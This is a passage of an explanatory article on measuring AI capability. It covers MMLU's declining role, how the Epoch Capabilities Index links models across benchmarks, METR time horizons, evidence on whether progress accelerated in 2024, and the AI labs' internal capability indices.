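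The lag shortened but has not kept shrinking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the gap as narrower than in January 2025. The LessWrong analysis finds it was smallest that month, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Interconnects estimates a steady gap of about six months. These accounts are easier to reconcile if the safety report was comparing against the year-long lag that Epoch AI had estimated before R1.

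The fall in the lag since 2024 is also partly due to faster progress by closed models. When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, it was only two ECI points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the average gaps in 2025 and 2026 were 7 and 8 points. Open models may therefore be further behind the frontier in capability than they were in July 2024, even though the lag in time has dropped from a year or more to a few months. July 2024 was an unusually good moment for open models, so a fair comparison would need an average for 2024 too.

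The ECI shows China at least four months behind the United States throughout. The claim that China had caught up by the end of 2024 therefore does not hold, at least as far as it relied on MMLU.

Seger also urged policymakers to spell out how an open model could lead to a specific harm, and then decide where to intervene. To do this, they need to know when open models will be able to carry out the dangerous task itself, such as writing working attacks on a browser. An MMLU score is very little help in predicting this date, and a general index can be off by several months.

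## What do analysts use now, and does MMLU still contribute?

Analysts now mostly use scales that combine many benchmarks, along with estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. MMLU is still part of one widely used combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where it helps place older and weaker models. It provides very little information about the leading models of 2026, and some other indices leave it out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the ten tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, which include expert-level exam questions and simulated office work but not MMLU.

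### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, and models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The method does not use training compute or release dates. Its equation is

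score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Each model has one value of C for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one D and one α for all models.

Psychologists use similar equations, called item response theory, to estimate people's ability from their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question, because developers often publish only the average score.

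They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Each model needed at least four scores, so that the benchmarks would overlap in the models they covered.

The scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

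### How MMLU links an old model to a new one

Suppose model A, from 2023, has a score on MMLU but not on a newer, harder test. Model C, from 2025, has a score only on the harder test, and model B has scores on both. The scores are invented.

| Model | MMLU score | MMLU score with guessing removed | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 40% | – |
| B | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| C | – | – | 60% |

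To remove guessing, subtract 25 points from the MMLU score and divide by 0.75, so that a model that only guesses gets zero. For a score p, the equation then gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose the slope is 2 for MMLU and 3 for the harder test. On MMLU, ln(p / (1 − p)) is −0.41 for model A and 1.39 for model B. Dividing the difference of 1.79 by the slope puts B 0.90 units above A. The same calculation on the harder test puts model C 0.60 units above B. Model C is therefore about 1.5 units above model A, even though A and C have no test in common.

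Neither test alone could have measured this gap well, because by the same equation C would score about 95% on MMLU, close to the ceiling, and A would score less than 2% on the harder test.

Three models are not enough to estimate the slopes, so the method requires other models with scores on both tests. If, after the logarithm is applied, the scores of two such models differ by 1 on MMLU and by 1.5 on the harder test, the harder test's slope must be 1.5 times MMLU's.

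An error in the linking model's score affects every comparison that depends on it. If practice on multiple-choice questions had raised B's MMLU score by 7.3 points and left the other scores unchanged, the true gap between A and C would be about 1.2 units instead of 1.5. In a real fit, B's scores on other benchmarks would offset part of this error.

### MMLU's place in the Epoch Capabilities Index

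The ECI applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI lists MMLU among the 14 benchmarks for which it uses scores reported by developers. The score expected from guessing counts as zero, as in the example. If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch AI also rescales its scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%.

Epoch AI added MMLU and other older tests because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. Scores near the floor or ceiling add little. In a least-squares fit with equally noisy scores, a score's weight depends on the square of the steepness, at that score, of the curve relating capability to score. An MMLU score of 90% has about a fifth of the weight of a score of 62.5%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and a score of 30% has about a sixteenth.

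MMLU is therefore most useful for models that score between roughly 40% and 85%, which include many open models from 2023 and 2024. It can't help place GPT-3, Gopher or Chinchilla on the ECI, because Epoch AI excludes models released before 2023, for which data are sparse.

Using developers' figures can overstate a model's capability, because a developer may publish only its best results and Epoch AI takes the highest score when a model has several on the same benchmark. To limit this bias, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. These checks work better for recent models with many independent scores than for older ones with few scores besides their developers'.

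### What the longer series shows

Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that set a new record when they came out. A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate uses data from 2023 onwards, and including earlier models lowers it to 0.42.

For the ECI, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate, that the record rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

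The combined scale of Ho and colleagues can show large gains after GPT-4, which MMLU could not. GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, and the ceiling left room for only about 10 more. On the combined scale, GPT-4 is 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is 1.0 units above GPT-4. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimates for early models are especially unreliable.

The series can also be used to estimate how quickly developers are learning to do more with the same compute. Ho and colleagues write

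C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three Llama families, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

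The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold fall, mostly because k differs between model families. The fall is fourfold a year with the Llama 2 value of k and 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 value. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, reports a much higher figure. A commenter objects that this result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for their level of capability that later models could match them with much less.

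Errors in estimated compute also affect the measured trend. If analysts overestimated compute fourfold for only the newest models in a two-year series, the true fall in compute would be roughly 12-fold a year instead of sixfold.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between about a second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

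The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, then fitted

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one for benchmarks, but a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of models' scores.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. It would fail about half of one-hour tasks, so it is not reliable for an hour's work. The ratio of five between the two horizons is typical of the models tested and gives a β of 0.86, which means the model would complete about 14% of eight-hour tasks.

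Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Time horizons measure several of the skills that MMLU omits, but mainly on well-defined software tasks, and models did worse on messier ones.

The unit also depends on whose time the researchers measure. When contractors worked on problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. So the same task can count as one hour or as most of a working day.

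Ho and colleagues found that their combined capability scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks, out of 38, that had enough models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The combined scale is therefore a better guide to performance on long software tasks than a typical single benchmark.

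Time horizons can saturate too. According to Globaia, the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend, and their best fit placed it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration.

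They had tested the method on simulated data. It usually noticed a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the pace has really doubled, and that the method always notices when it has. After an alarm, the chance is

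0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 23%

so an alarm is a reason to look for other evidence.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, added a combined mathematics index and one other measure.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the other measure as WeirdML, which showed no acceleration. The essay argues that the other three may share the same distortion. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as developers began releasing reasoning models. The newer benchmarks have steeper slopes, so they may exaggerate differences between such models. METR's tasks have a similar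 shift, from very short tasks to longer ones that separate models more sharply.

The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive. An acceleration in 2024 is still likely, since reasoning models changed how developers train AI. But the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizons are not three independent confirmations of it.

### The laboratories' own indices

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. According to the method notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version uses item response theory to combine internal and external benchmarks.

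Kaplan published results from this index in December 2026, in reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. Kaplan's objection is that loss does not register what models gain from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

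| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss score 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic's index agrees closely with the public ECI on o1 and o3, which score 142.7 and 147.1 in Epoch AI's data. The two indexes may differ more for newer models. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference.

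A laboratory can include unreleased models in its own charts. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts. The latest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released one. Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's index to estimate that the company's pace of progress had about doubled. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer unreleased models.

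Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved.

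The two assessments may measure acceleration differently, and a change in the slope of Anthropic's index could come from the tests as well as the models. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic is speeding up while Google DeepMind is not. To compare the two companies' rates of progress, an outsider would need scores for both companies' models on the same tests.

### One number or several?

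A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.81. But the errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This fits a pattern that Epoch AI found by another method and called "Claudiness".

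The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, and the growth rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. The scale also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still score near zero on them.

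They also checked whether models had been tuned to popular tests. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported than on others. That gap equals about two and a half months of progress, but it was not statistically significant. The check covered only benchmarks created since 2024, so it does not show whether MMLU scores are inflated.

One alternative is to estimate several capabilities for each model, as observational scaling laws do, and to weight each capability separately for each benchmark. A model can then score high on coding and low on vision, instead of having one ranking for both. But this requires more data, and many combinations of capabilities and weights can fit the same benchmark scores equally well. Analysts therefore have to add assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on its predecessor.

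Epoch AI offers a simpler option, with separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. To get a score in one of these fields, a model normally needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

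Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes this, arguing that although a model with a clearly higher score is probably more capable, no existing scale can measure how much more.

How much capability a rise in score represents depends on the curve analysts choose. With a sigmoid of slope 1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each represent one unit of capability. With a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first rise represents about one and a half times as much capability as the second. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which gains in capability are equal.

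Time horizons have a real unit, but treating minutes as units of capability leads to odd results. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, though it amounted to 1.3 doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, one doubling corresponded to about 5 points, so the ECI's steady line and the steep curve of time horizons can describe the same progress.

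The objection is most damaging to claims about the pace of progress. If any order-preserving change to the scale is allowed, a steady trend can become an acceleration or a slowdown. Comparisons at a fixed level of capability are safer. As long as the scale ranks the models correctly, such changes don't affect the date when an open model matched GPT-4 or the price of the cheapest model that did.
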